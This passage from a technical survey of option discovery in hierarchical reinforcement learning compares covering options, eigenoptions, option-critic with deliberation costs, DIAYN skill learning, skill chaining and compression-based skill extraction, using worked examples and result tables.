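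However, this link barely helps with planning. If the goal is at one end, the link reduces planning from 12 passes to 11, whereas the best single option reduces it to six. The link helps only the cell at the far end, because from every other cell the route through the link is longer than the direct route. This is consistent with tests by Ivanov and colleagues, in which options that joined corners saved fewer passes than options between central cells.

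Jinnai and colleagues compared eight covering options with eight eigenoptions on two grids. To simplify the comparison, they turned the eigenoptions into point options, each running between the two extreme states of its eigenvector.

| Task | Options added | Connectivity | Reported expected cover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | none | 0.023 | 1094.8 |
| Four rooms | 8 eigenoptions | 0.054 | 695.9 |
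| Four rooms | 8 covering options | 0.065 | 672.0 |
| Open 9 × 9 grid | none | 0.12 | 460.5 |
| Open 9 × 9 grid | 8 eigenoptions | 0.19 | 261.5 |
| Open 9 × 9 grid | 8 covering options | 0.24 | 258.6 |

In the four-rooms environment, covering options cut the reported time by 39%, and eigenoptions cut it by 36%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from connecting distant states, and repeating the calculation after each new link adds only a little.

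The last column probably gives the average time to reach the hardest goal rather than the cover time. On the open grid without options, its value of 460.5 is exactly the average number of steps that a random walk takes from one corner to the opposite corner, if each border cell has one extra move that leaves the agent in place. Visiting every cell must take longer, because the walk also has to reach the other two corners, and a standard lower bound puts the expected cover time at 778 steps or more. The four-rooms figures presumably come from the same calculation. The time to reach the hardest goal is still a useful measure for an agent looking for a single reward, and the improvement is large.

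### How much the connectivity bound guarantees

The upper bound on cover time is very loose. For the open 9 × 9 grid, it is more than 900,000 steps, ignoring the $o(1)$ term, while the true cover time is below 2,300. Reducing the bound therefore doesn't guarantee faster exploration, and we can't use it to predict the size of any speedup. However, when Jinnai and colleagues generated 100 random 10-node graphs with equal numbers of edges, those with higher connectivity tended to have lower cover times.

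They also prove that each round of the loop improves the bound, as long as no other eigenvector shares the second smallest eigenvalue. If two eigenvectors share it, no single link can raise the connectivity. This happens on the open 9 × 9 grid, where the horizontal and vertical patterns have the same eigenvalue, so the first link leaves the connectivity at 0.12.

The proof has a gap because it mixes two versions of the Laplacian. The guaranteed increase, which comes from work by Ghosh and Boyd, applies to $D - A$, and the connectivities in the table also fit $D - A$. The bound on cover time uses the normalised version, whose connectivity can fall when we add an edge. For example, in a graph with one central node and three neighbours, joining two of the neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.77. On a grid, where most cells have the same number of neighbours, the two versions behave similarly.

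Adding a link can even slow exploration. A random walk that starts at the left end of the 13-cell corridor visits every cell in 144 steps on average. Adding a two-way option between the first and third cells raises the average to at least 162, because the walk spends more time among the cells near its start. Jinnai and colleagues mention this effect, a version of Braess's paradox, as one reason even a good set of links is hard to find.

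### Is minimising cover time NP-hard?

The covering-options paper does not prove that finding options that minimise cover time is NP-hard, although the survey by Klissarov and colleagues credits it with a proof. Both the preprint of March 2019 and the version published at ICML that June say that the problem is thought to be NP-hard but that nobody has proved it. Both versions also cite a 2008 proof by Mosk-Aoyama that adding edges to maximise algebraic connectivity is NP-hard. Klissarov and colleagues may have confused the two results.

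Maximising connectivity is hard, but that doesn't imply that minimising cover time is hard. Connectivity appears only in an upper bound on cover time, so the links that raise connectivity most may not be the ones that reduce cover time most. Judging by the papers on covering options, the hardness of minimising cover time was still a conjecture in 2019. Covering options therefore use a greedy approximation to maximising connectivity as a proxy for minimising cover time, which is probably hard too.

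In an October 2026 preprint, *How Hard Is It to Compute Cover Time?*, Aghazadeh proves that deciding whether a graph's expected cover time is at most a given number is #P-hard. The problem is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, so a fast method for it would also solve every problem in NP. The result holds both for a fixed starting state and for the least favourable one.

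Finding the fewest options that bring the expected cover time under an exact cap is therefore also hard. The answer is zero exactly when the original graph already meets the cap, so any method that finds the fewest options would also decide whether the graph meets the cap, which Aghazadeh proves is hard. The difficulty comes from measuring cover time exactly, since the cap may differ from the true value by a tiny amount. Efficient algorithms can approximate cover time. The result does not show that it is hard to choose the best $k$ links, or to find a set that roughly meets a cap.

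### Options that can start anywhere

Each covering option can start in only one state, whereas an eigenoption can start almost anywhere. In the 13-cell corridor, an agent exploring at random takes an average of 36 decisions to get from an end to the middle. Adding eigenoptions to the two ends raises this to 2,700, but adding covering options between the ends raises it only to 42, because the agent can choose them only when it is already at an end. This restriction also means that a learning agent rarely gets to use them.

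Jinnai and colleagues tested both kinds with Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates the value of each action from experience. On six small tasks, including the two grids and the Towers of Hanoi, covering options did at least as well as eigenoptions. But they averaged the results over only five runs, and the main comparison used the point versions of eigenoptions, which lack the wide start sets of the originals.

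Machado and colleagues compared eigenoptions and covering options in their original forms on ten tasks in the four rooms, each with its own start and goal, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Four eigenoptions were enough to speed up learning, but covering options did not help on any task. The agents used options only when they made a random exploratory choice, on 5% of decisions, so an agent would seldom have been in a state where a covering option could start at those moments. An agent that also learned the value of choosing each option might use covering options more often, though it would have more to learn.

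The gap widened when the agents had to work out the graph from their own experience. Eigenoptions remained useful, but covering options greatly increased the average number of decisions needed to get between two states. The loop relies on each new link changing the graph, but if the agent rarely uses the link, its data look the same as before and the next round finds much the same option again. In Jinnai and colleagues' own online tests, by contrast, agents with covering options reliably found the goal in a large maze, while an agent with only primitive actions never reached it.

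Machado and colleagues designed covering eigenoptions to combine the strengths of both methods. The agent explores for one episode, adds one eigenoption that leads towards states it has seldom visited, and repeats. It chooses an option for only 5% of its decisions, so that options do not dominate its behaviour. In the four rooms, with 100-step episodes that always began in the same corner, the agent took an average of 2,301 steps to visit every state over 100 runs, compared with 27,032 for a random walk. A random walk explores poorly, so this comparison shows how much the options can help a poor explorer, but not how the method compares with algorithms designed for exploration.

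This agent learns the successor representation, a table of how often it can expect to visit each state from each other state, with later visits discounted. The agent updates the table a little after each move it observes. When it explores at random, the table has essentially the same eigenvectors as the Laplacian, in reverse order, so the agent can obtain them from experience without building the Laplacian.

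### Learning the eigenvectors with neural networks

A table with a row for every state is impossible when the state is a camera image or the joint angles of a robot. A neural network can take its place. It receives a state and returns several numbers, one for each eigenvector the agent wants. Training makes use of the fact that the early eigenvectors change little along each edge. It minimises the average of

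$$\big(f_i(s) - f_i(s')\big)^2$$

over pairs of consecutive states, where $f_i(s)$ is the network's $i$-th output. On its own, this would make every output constant, so training also requires the outputs to have a fixed size and to be uncorrelated with one another.

These requirements still allow the network to return mixtures of the eigenvectors. The augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO), which Gomez and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes this ambiguity by ordering the outputs. Each output must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and only the later output of a pair adjusts to meet this requirement. The first output can therefore settle on the first eigenvector, the second on the second, and so on. Klissarov and colleagues call ALLO the current state of the art.

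The option reward is then $f_i(s') - f_i(s)$, as before. Finding the exact peak of an approximate function is unreliable, so options in large tasks often end at random, for example with probability 1/10 at each step for an average length of ten steps. Point options also need wider start sets, as they did on the robots that Ivanov and colleagues used, so a 2020 extension of covering options lets an option start anywhere in a region. In Pinball, a continuous-state task in which a ball must pass through narrow gaps, the extension's first option led to the edge of the area that a random walk had visited. Exploring from there took the agent into new areas, and the next option led farther out.

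Since 2023, researchers have applied learned eigenvectors to much larger tasks. In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues report that a 2023 method by Klissarov and Machado explored well in three-dimensional navigation tasks and in Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. The options also remained useful when the goal and the layout of the environment changed. Two papers from 2026 use learned eigenvectors for continuous control. The survey gives no scores for any of these results, so it supports the claim that the approach works at this scale but does not show how large the gain is.

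Most of the training objectives assume that the agent can sample states evenly from the whole task, which it cannot do before it has explored. This problem is more serious in large tasks. If the agent has seen only one room, the eigenvectors describe that room, and the options lead to its corners. Current methods deal with this by alternating between exploring and learning new options, as covering eigenoptions do, so they depend on each round of options taking the agent somewhere new.

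The Laplacian methods also assume that the agent can undo every move. A drop from a ledge breaks this assumption, because the graph then has an edge in only one direction. Theophilou and Şimşek (2025) added counts of how often the agent had visited each state. Klissarov and colleagues report that the change improved exploration in small tasks and handled one-way moves better.

### Several levels from modularity

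The methods so far give one layer of options above the primitive actions. Graph modularity offers a way to build several. It scores a division of the graph into clusters by comparing the share of edges that fall inside clusters with the share expected if edges joined states at random:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{m_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $m_c$ is the number inside cluster $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of edge ends at the cluster's states. In the symmetrical four-rooms grid, with each doorway assigned to one of the two rooms it connects, dividing the graph into the four rooms scores 0.73. Dividing it into two halves of two rooms each scores 0.49, and leaving it whole scores 0.

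An option can then take the agent from one cluster to a neighbouring one. In a larger building, clusters of cells might be rooms, and clusters of rooms might be floors. An option for changing floors could call the options for changing rooms, which would call primitive actions. Klissarov and colleagues report that Evans and Şimşek (2023) used modularity to learn such hierarchies efficiently, with each level operating at a different timescale.

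Modularity also helps choose the number of options, because the best-scoring division determines the number of clusters, whereas users of eigenoptions or covering options have to choose that number by hand. However, quite different divisions can score almost the same. In the four rooms, splitting every room into a block of two rows and a block of three scores 0.72, almost as much as keeping the rooms whole, but gives twice as many clusters and so more options between them. Modularity also needs an explicit graph, so it does not extend to images or robot joints as readily as the eigenvectors do.

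None of these graph measures includes reward unless someone adds it, as Şimşek and Barto did with their weights. A covering option may connect two distant states that no task uses, and an eigenoption may lead through states where the agent is penalised. Tse and colleagues (2025) replaced the successor representation with a version that includes reward, and their options behaved differently around penalties. But the agent must first find some rewards or penalties, and the resulting options depend on the task in which it found them.

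## Learning sub-behaviours from reward and from diversity objectives

Graph methods pick out particular states, such as doorways or far corners, and build options that lead there. Another family of methods learns options without picking out states. The user fixes the number of options, often at four or eight, and gives each option adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. The agent then changes these parameters in small steps to raise a score, which is either the task's reward or a measure of how much the options differ from one another.

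This avoids the combinatorial search that makes the smallest-set problem NP-hard, but only because it solves a different problem. Gradual changes can stop at a set that no small change improves, even though a very different set would be much better. Neither score includes the number of planning passes, and the user chooses the number of options. The methods therefore guarantee nothing about how small the set could have been or how fast a planner would run with it.

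### Option-critic

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the best-known method for learning options from reward. The agent learns each option's policy and stopping rule, along with a high-level policy that picks a new option whenever one stops. Any option can start in any state. The agent needs no subgoals, extra rewards or demonstrations.

If option $o$ is running in state $s$, the value of taking primitive action $a$ is

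$$Q_U(s,o,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,U(o,s')$$

where $U(o,s')$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ with $o$ still running. On arrival, the option stops with probability $\beta_o(s')$ and otherwise continues:

$$U(o,s') = \big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\,Q_\Omega(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V_\Omega(s')$$

Here $Q_\Omega(s',o)$ is the value of carrying on with $o$, and $V_\Omega(s')$ is the value of choosing an option afresh. Bacon and colleagues worked out how the expected discounted reward $J$ changes with the parameters $\theta$ of the option policies and the parameters $\vartheta$ of the stopping rules:

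$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{s,o} \mu(s,o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\,Q_U(s,o,a)$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \vartheta} = -\sum_{s',o} \mu(s',o)\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,\big[Q_\Omega(s',o) - V_\Omega(s')\big]$$

The weight $\mu$ measures how often the agent is in a state with a given option running, with later visits discounted. The gradient for $\theta$ makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward in the whole task, including after the option ends. The gradient for $\vartheta$ depends on the difference in square brackets, which is the advantage of continuing. If continuing is worth less than choosing afresh, the option becomes more likely to stop there.

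Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four rooms by moving the goal after 1,000 episodes. Over 350 runs, it recovered faster on average than two flat agents. When the agent had four or eight options, they tended to stop near doorways, although the agent had no information about where the doorways were. An agent with eight options beat DQN, a flat agent, on three of the four Atari games tested.

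Options with learned stopping rules may be of little use to a planner. For example, if an option walks towards the goal of the twelve-state corridor and has a 0.5 probability of stopping at each state it reaches, value iteration still needs twelve passes to compute exact values, because each state's value depends partly on its neighbour's. It needs ten if errors of up to 0.01 are acceptable, whereas one point option from distance 7 reduces planning to six passes. Option-critic also doesn't learn the reward and transition models that value iteration requires.

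### Why options shrink to one step

When every option is available everywhere, the agent can always switch to the best one, so $V_\Omega(s')$ is the largest of the option values. The running option's advantage is therefore zero if it is the best option and negative otherwise. As Liu and Jing point out in *When Do Options Help?* (2026), this means the update can only raise the stopping probability. Value estimates are noisy during training, so the option that looks best in a state keeps changing. Whenever the running option's estimated value is not the highest, the option becomes more likely to stop in that state, and no later update reverses the change.

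The advantage can be slightly positive if $V_\Omega$ is instead the average value under a high-level policy that sometimes explores. Suppose three options are worth 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70 in some state, and the agent picks the best one 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Choosing again is then worth 0.796, so the best option has an advantage of 0.004. This favours continuing, but errors in the estimates can easily be larger than the advantage.

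Reward alone gives no reason to prefer long options. Primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP optimally, and an agent that reconsiders at every step loses nothing if reconsidering is not penalised. Harb, Bacon and colleagues found in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) that without a correction, the average stopping probability on Atari games quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted a single step.

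### Charging for each switch

Harb and colleagues' correction is a deliberation cost $\eta$, which the agent pays each time an option stops and it has to choose again. The idea is that choosing takes computation, while following an option that is already running takes very little. In the stopping gradient, the cost simply adds $\eta$ to the advantage:

$$Q_\Omega(s',o) - V_\Omega(s') + \eta$$

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) interprets $\eta$ as the margin by which another option must beat the current one to replace it. The table uses $\eta = 0.03$ for the three options above, with $V_\Omega$ equal to the best value, 0.80.

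| Value of running option | Advantage | Effect without a cost | Advantage plus 0.03 | Effect with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | none | 0.03 | stops less often |
| 0.78 | −0.02 | stops more often | 0.01 | stops less often |
| 0.70 | −0.10 | stops more often | −0.07 | stops more often |

Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ after each step, its average cost per step is $\eta(1-\gamma\kappa)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this average is $\eta$ for a one-step option and about $0.11\eta$ for an option that continues with probability 0.9.

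In Amidar, a maze-like Atari game, options trained with this cost lasted for long stretches and stopped at intersections, where the agent has a real decision to make. The cost also improved scores up to a point:

| Game | Flat agent (A3C) | Options, no cost | $\eta = 0.01$ | $\eta = 0.02$ | $\eta = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 284 | 512 | 535 | 880 | 854 |
| Asterix | 6,723 | 1,950 | 4,700 | 5,400 | 3,000 |
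| Breakout | 552 | 395 | 421 | 430 | 363 |
| Hero | 28,766 | 2,625 | 19,805 | 20,100 | 13,490 |

The flat agent scored higher than every version with options in this table on three of the four games. The comparison is rough because the flat agent's scores come from games with different starting positions. For the versions with options in the table, the stopping gradient included only the cost of the next switch. When Harb and colleagues also included the cost of later switches, the results became erratic. Two of the resulting versions beat the flat agent on Asterix, with scores of 6,800 and 8,700, but the score on Hero ranged from 0 with $\eta = 0.005$ to 19,745 with $\eta = 0.03$. The right cost also depends on the size of the rewards, so the user has to tune it for each task.

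### When one option does everything

If $\eta$ is too large, the penalty for switching always outweighs the benefit, and the agent keeps one option for the whole episode. This can also happen without a penalty. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) explain in *Diversity is All You Need* that a high-level policy avoids options that look bad, so those options get no practice and never improve. They also describe a less obvious failure, in which every option tries to do the whole task. The agent may then use all its options but gain nothing from having more than one.

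*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that option-critic is equivalent to standard reinforcement learning when it uses a single option that never stops or options that last one step. In both cases the hierarchical policy becomes a flat agent with extra parameters. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one remedy, Interest Option-Critic, which learns a start set for each option so that the agent uses the option only in certain states.

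### What the extra options contribute

Part of the original evidence for option-critic, often repeated in later work, was that agents with more options reach the goal faster in the four rooms. Liu and Jing tested whether this has anything to do with options lasting several steps. They trained some agents whose options had learned stopping rules and others whose options were forced to stop after every step. In one version of the task, every move gave a reward of −1, so the best policy was the shortest path. After training, they calculated the average number of steps each agent needed to reach the goal, with a limit of 1,000.

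| Number of options | Learned stopping | Forced to stop every step | Forced to stop, trained with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Adding options helped about equally with learned and forced stopping, so the improvement did not come from options that last several steps. In the last column, the agents made 10% of their moves at random during training but not during the test. With these random moves, one option did better than eight options had done without them, and adding more options made the results worse. An agent with one option is a flat agent, so better exploration provided the whole benefit that the hierarchy had given.

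Liu and Jing trace the failure to the settings of the original four-rooms experiment. The learning rate was 0.25 and the temperature, which controls how strongly a policy favours its preferred action, was 0.001, so every estimated advantage was multiplied by 250. If an action is estimated to be 0.008 better than average, one update raises its probability from 25% to about 71%. With a difference of 0.032, the probability reaches about 99.9%. The option then almost never tries anything else in that state and stops learning there, even if the action is wrong. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis.

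Under these settings, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 60% of states, however many options the agent had. But the share of states in which every option was stuck fell from 59% to 4% as the number of options grew. The extra options acted as backups for one another, but their failures overlapped, so $K$ options worked only about as well as $K/2$ independent ones.

A second experiment used the original reward of 1 at the goal and averaged results over five versions of the task, one in which moves never failed and four with random movement. Liu and Jing trained each agent for 500 episodes, copied it, and added random moves to the training of one copy. With one option, the copy trained with random moves needed 55.4 steps, compared with 306.7 for the other copy, and the random moves helped in all 350 pairs. With eight options, the copy trained with random moves needed slightly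 more steps than the other, 60.4 compared with 56.4.

With this reward, the effect of learned stopping also depended on the number of options. In late training, learned stopping took 12% to 24% fewer steps than forced stopping with two options, about the same number with four, and 11% to 37% more with eight. Liu and Jing's explanation is that the learned stopping rule can block exploration. The high-level policy might otherwise switch to an option whose value is still uncertain, but the rule keeps the current option running because its estimated value is higher. In the worst case, the reward lost this way grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas with forced stopping the loss grows only logarithmically.

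These experiments give good reason to doubt the four-rooms result, but they cover only part of option-critic. Other implementations need not use such an extreme temperature, and the Atari agents' training penalised policies that became too predictable. In two continuous versions of the four rooms with neural networks, learned stopping had no consistent effect. The analysis also concerns stopping rules that maximise reward alone, so it does not apply to agents with a deliberation cost.

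### When switching has a real price

The deliberation cost in Atari is artificial, since the game doesn't slow down when the agent switches options. In some large language models, switching does take time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). If the experts don't all fit in the graphics processor's memory, the computer has to load them as the model uses them.

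In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Shen and Henderson (2026) used option-critic with a deliberation cost to reduce this switching in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each of its 24 layers has 32 experts and uses four per token. Each option restricts a layer to a set of 16 experts, and the primitive actions are the tokens the model writes. The reward measures how closely the output matches the original model's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and general knowledge in several languages (MMMLU).

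| | Original model | $\eta = 0.02$ | $\eta = 0.03$ | $\eta = 0.04$ | Best fixed set or pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 71.5 | 64.0 | 58.5 | 55.0 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 79.5 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 55.5 |
| MMMLU | 67.5 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 48.0 |
| Tokens with a switch | 55–59% | about 4% | about 1.3% | about 1.2% | none |

At the lowest switching penalty, an option lasts about 24 tokens on average and the model keeps 88% to 91% of its accuracy. Keeping only 16 experts per layer in the processor's memory would save about 37% of that memory. Raising the penalty $\eta$ from 0.03 to 0.04 hardly reduces switching further but lowers accuracy by 3.5 to 7 points. With only eight experts per option, accuracy on MATH falls to 27.5% even at the lowest penalty.

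The options clearly last longer than one step, and saving memory is a concrete reason to want them. How much the learned switching contributes to accuracy is less clear. The training also adjusts the model's own weights, while the baselines only remove experts or weights, so some of the advantage may come from the extra training. It would be useful to compare against a model trained the same way that changes its experts at fixed intervals. Each accuracy figure comes from 200 questions, with a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, and Shen and Henderson report one training run per setting. They measured switching but not the speed of the running system.

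### Rewarding options for being different

An agent can also learn options before it has a task, by trying to make them different from one another. The method that Eysenbach and colleagues proposed in 2018 is known as DIAYN, after the initials of the paper's title. It uses a second network, the discriminator, that guesses from a state which option is running. In this literature the options are usually called skills. Training repeats four steps:

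1. Pick a skill $z$ at random, each with equal probability, and follow it for a whole episode.
2. In each state $s$ along the way, let the discriminator estimate the probability $q(z \mid s)$ that this skill is running.
3. Reward the skill for being easy to recognise.
4. Train the discriminator on the states that the skill visited.

The reward is

$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of picking the skill in the first place. With eight skills, $p(z)$ is 1/8, and $-\log p(z)$ is about 2.08 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

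| Discriminator's probability for the right skill | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 2.08 |
| 1/2 (undecided between two skills) | 1.39 |
| 1/8 (no idea) | 0 |
| 1/100 (almost certain that it is another skill) | −2.53 |

The term $-\log p(z)$ is the same for every skill, but it removes an incentive to end episodes early. Without it, the reward would be $\log q(z \mid s)$, which is never positive, so a skill could do best by ending the episode as soon as possible, for instance by making the robot fall over. Adding the term, which equals 2.08 here, makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so the skill gains more reward by continuing.

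Each skill also gets a bonus for acting as randomly as possible. A skill that moves at random near another skill's states will often stray into them and become hard to recognise, so the bonus pushes skills apart. Eysenbach and colleagues calculated that in a simple grid, the best skills divide the states evenly, with each skill wandering over its own share. They also found that the objective favours divisions with short borders, because a skill at a border has to avoid some moves and so acts less randomly. In a task with two rooms, the border would tend to fall at the doorway, which graph methods also pick out.

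DIAYN avoids both of option-critic's collapses by design. Its skills cannot get shorter, because each lasts for a whole episode in training and for a fixed number of steps afterwards. No single skill can take over during training, because each gets an equal share of episodes. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned these shares and was soon training only a handful of skills.

On simulated robots, DIAYN learned to run, hop and flip without any task reward. A four-legged robot, the ant, learned to walk along many curves, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a high-level policy to choose among the skills on two tasks. It picked a skill every 100 steps for the ant, which had to visit five waypoints in order, and every ten steps for a running robot, which had to jump hurdles. This approach did better than three flat agents (TRPO, SAC and VIME)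 on both tasks. It did better still on the ant task when the discriminator was given only the position of the ant's centre of mass. This steered the skills towards moving around, but someone had to know that movement would matter. A separate test fine-tuned the best skill for a single task and compared the result with training from scratch, but the comparison did not count the experience DIAYN had used to learn the skills.

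DIAYN skills are easy to tell apart, but their randomness is a drawback for planning because a planner also needs skills to end in predictable places. A skill that wanders evenly over half a grid may end anywhere in that half, so the planner can predict little about where the skill will take the agent.

### Which tasks can diverse skills serve?

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, studied what this kind of objective can achieve. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later visits discounted. The possible shares form a shape with flat sides and corners. If the reward depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some reward.

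They proved that skills which maximise the objective also lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some task. But apart from special cases with exact ties, the objective yields at most as many distinct skills as there are states, while there can be up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners. With ten states and four actions, there are at most ten distinct skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. The set therefore generally leaves out the best policy for some tasks, no matter how many skills the user asks for, and the surplus skills are copies. One three-state example has only two distinct skills.

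The limit applies to an agent that uses one skill for the whole task. An agent that switches between skills can do more. In a corridor, for example, it can reach any cell using only "always left" and "always right", although neither skill stops there. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how good a hierarchical policy built from the skills can be, but Eysenbach and colleagues warn that such a policy may not be optimal.

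Their positive result is about using the skills as a starting point for learning. Suppose an agent starts from the average of the skills' state distributions, $\rho$, and moves to a new distribution $\rho^*$ to suit a reward it has just received. Its total loss is

$$\max_{\rho^+} \mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)$$

The first two terms are the reward the agent still misses compared with the best distribution $\rho^+$, and the last is a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. No other starting distribution gives a smaller loss on the worst possible reward function. However, this result assumes that the agent can adjust its state distribution directly and exactly, without collecting data or working out which actions produce the new distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of learning idealised and somewhat unrealistic.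 Their analysis also lets the probability of choosing each skill vary, whereas DIAYN keeps these probabilities equal.

The paper states its own smallest-set problem, which is to find the fewest policies that include one for every corner. Eysenbach and colleagues know of no tractable algorithm for it. When the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, even writing down the answer takes exponential time. This problem is not equivalent to the smallest-set problem for planning, because it requires covering every possible reward, while the planning problem allows the agent to combine options with primitive actions.

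### Skill chaining and goal-conditioned hierarchies

Skill chaining, which Konidaris and Barto introduced in 2009, builds options backwards from a goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal from nearby. It then learns the option's start set, the states from which the option works, from successful and failed attempts. Next, it learns an option that reaches that start set, and it keeps adding options this way until the chain reaches the agent's usual starting point.

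In the twelve-state corridor, suppose each option can start in any of four states. The first takes the agent to the goal from states between 1 and 4 steps away. The second starts between 5 and 8 steps from the goal and ends 4 steps from it, and the third starts between 9 and 12 steps away and ends 8 steps away. Value iteration then takes three passes, whereas it took five with a chain of three point options, because each point option could start in only one state. The method assumes that the agent can reach the goal at least occasionally before it has any options. It also needs each option to be reliable, because if each of the three succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 73% of the time. Bacon and colleagues note that in the original version, the agent also couldn't use a new option until ten episodes had passed.

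A goal-conditioned hierarchy has a single low-level policy that takes a target as an input. The high-level policy sets a new target, often at fixed intervals, and the low-level policy gets a reward for approaching it. Dayan and Hinton's feudal reinforcement learning (1993) is an early version. Each target defines a different option, so there can be as many options as states. The problem is then to choose good targets during the task rather than to find a small set of options.

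This approach requires a sensible measure of distance, and straight-line distance is a poor one in a U-shaped maze. The targets must also be reachable in the time allowed. The low-level policy keeps changing during training, so a target that was once out of reach may become easy, making the high-level policy's past experience misleading. Klissarov and colleagues list this instability, called non-stationarity, among the main challenges of discovering options.

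### Signs of failure in the logs

Reward curves can look healthy while the options do nothing useful, so it is worth recording how long options last, how often the agent uses each one, and how much they overlap. For length, Shen and Henderson use the switch rate, which for a sequence of $T$ steps and a single layer is

$$\frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\big[o_t \neq o_{t-1}\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the option changed and 0 otherwise. The log should also count how often options stop. An agent can stop at every step and pick the same option again each time, which gives a low switch rate although every option lasts one step.

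Eysenbach and colleagues measured usage in 2018 with the effective number of skills, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the usage shares. Eight equally used options give 8. If one option gets 93% of the steps and the other seven get 1% each, the result is about 1.5. We can measure overlap between two options by comparing the actions they choose in the same states.

| Failure | Option length | Usage share | Overlap |
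|---|---|---|---|
| Options shrink | stops at almost every step | may look even | may be low |
| One option does everything | often close to the episode length | effective number near 1 | uninformative, as the rest are untrained |
| Every option does the whole task | may look normal | may look even | high, and each option can finish the task alone |
| Diversity training produces copies | fixed by the user | even by design | high, and with two copies among eight skills their reward stays near 1.39 |
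| Options get stuck on wrong actions | may look normal | may look even | options fail in some of the same states |

Stuck options are the hardest to spot. In a task small enough to solve exactly, Liu and Jing compare each option's preferred action with the best actions in every state. In some states all the options are wrong, which more exploration within the options can fix. In others a good option exists but the high-level policy picks a bad one, so that policy needs to improve. In a larger task, where the best actions are unknown, one can train two copies of a partly trained agent further, adding some random moves to the training of only one, and then test both without random moves. If the copy trained with random moves does much better, the options were probably stuck.

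## Extracting sub-behaviours from recorded behaviour and language models

Option-critic and DIAYN learn options from the agent's own practice. Often, recordings of competent behaviour already exist, such as human demonstrations or the logs of earlier agents, and the problem becomes choosing which pieces to keep. A single recording of 100 steps contains 5,050 unbroken stretches, any of which could become an option.

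### Describing recordings briefly

One way to choose is to look for sub-behaviours that make the recordings quick to describe. If the same stretch occurs many times, we can define it once, give it a name, and write the name wherever the stretch occurs. The minimum description length principle turns this into an objective:

$$L(D) = L(D \mid \theta) + L(\theta)$$

$D$ is the set of recordings and $\theta$ is the set of sub-behaviours, or skills. The first term is the length of the message, which lists the names needed to reproduce the recordings. The second term is the length of the skills' definitions.

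Suppose we have four recordings of 12 moves each on a grid, all made up of two patterns, A (up, up, right) and B (left, left, down), in the orders ABBA, AABB, BABA and BBAA. The best code uses fewer bits for more frequent names, and a name used with frequency $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Each move in a definition takes 2 bits because there are four possible moves. The table ignores the few bits needed to mark where a definition ends.

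| Skills | Names per recording | Average bits per name | Message for all four | Definitions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves only | 12 | 1.92 | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| A and B | 4 | 1 | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| One skill per recording | 1 | 2 | 8 | 96 | 104 |

The total is lowest when the skills are A and B. Using one skill per recording would make the message shortest, but those skills are useless for a new task that requires the order ABAB. This is the same trivial answer as the option that solves a whole task. The length of the definitions rules it out, and is the only part of the objective that penalises a large set.

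The exact problem remains hard even with recordings. Storer and Szymanski proved in 1982 that finding the shortest description of a text using a dictionary of repeated strings is NP-hard in several natural versions.

### Learning options via compression

An agent rarely repeats itself exactly when it has to walk around obstacles or fetch objects from different places. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore compresses recordings with neural networks. Its method, LOVE, splits each recording into segments, labels each segment with one of $K$ skills, and learns a policy and a stopping rule for each skill. Each policy's actions depend on the current state, so a skill for fetching an object can work wherever the object is.

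Earlier methods trained the skills only to reproduce the recorded actions. But one-step skills can do this perfectly, and so can one skill per recording. LOVE adds a measure of message length:

$$\min_\theta \; n_s\, H(z) \quad \text{subject to reproducing the recordings well enough}$$

where $n_s$ is the average number of skills per recording and $H(z)$ is the entropy of skill usage, which is the average length of a name. With A and B in the example, the result is $4 \times 1 = 4$ bits per recording.

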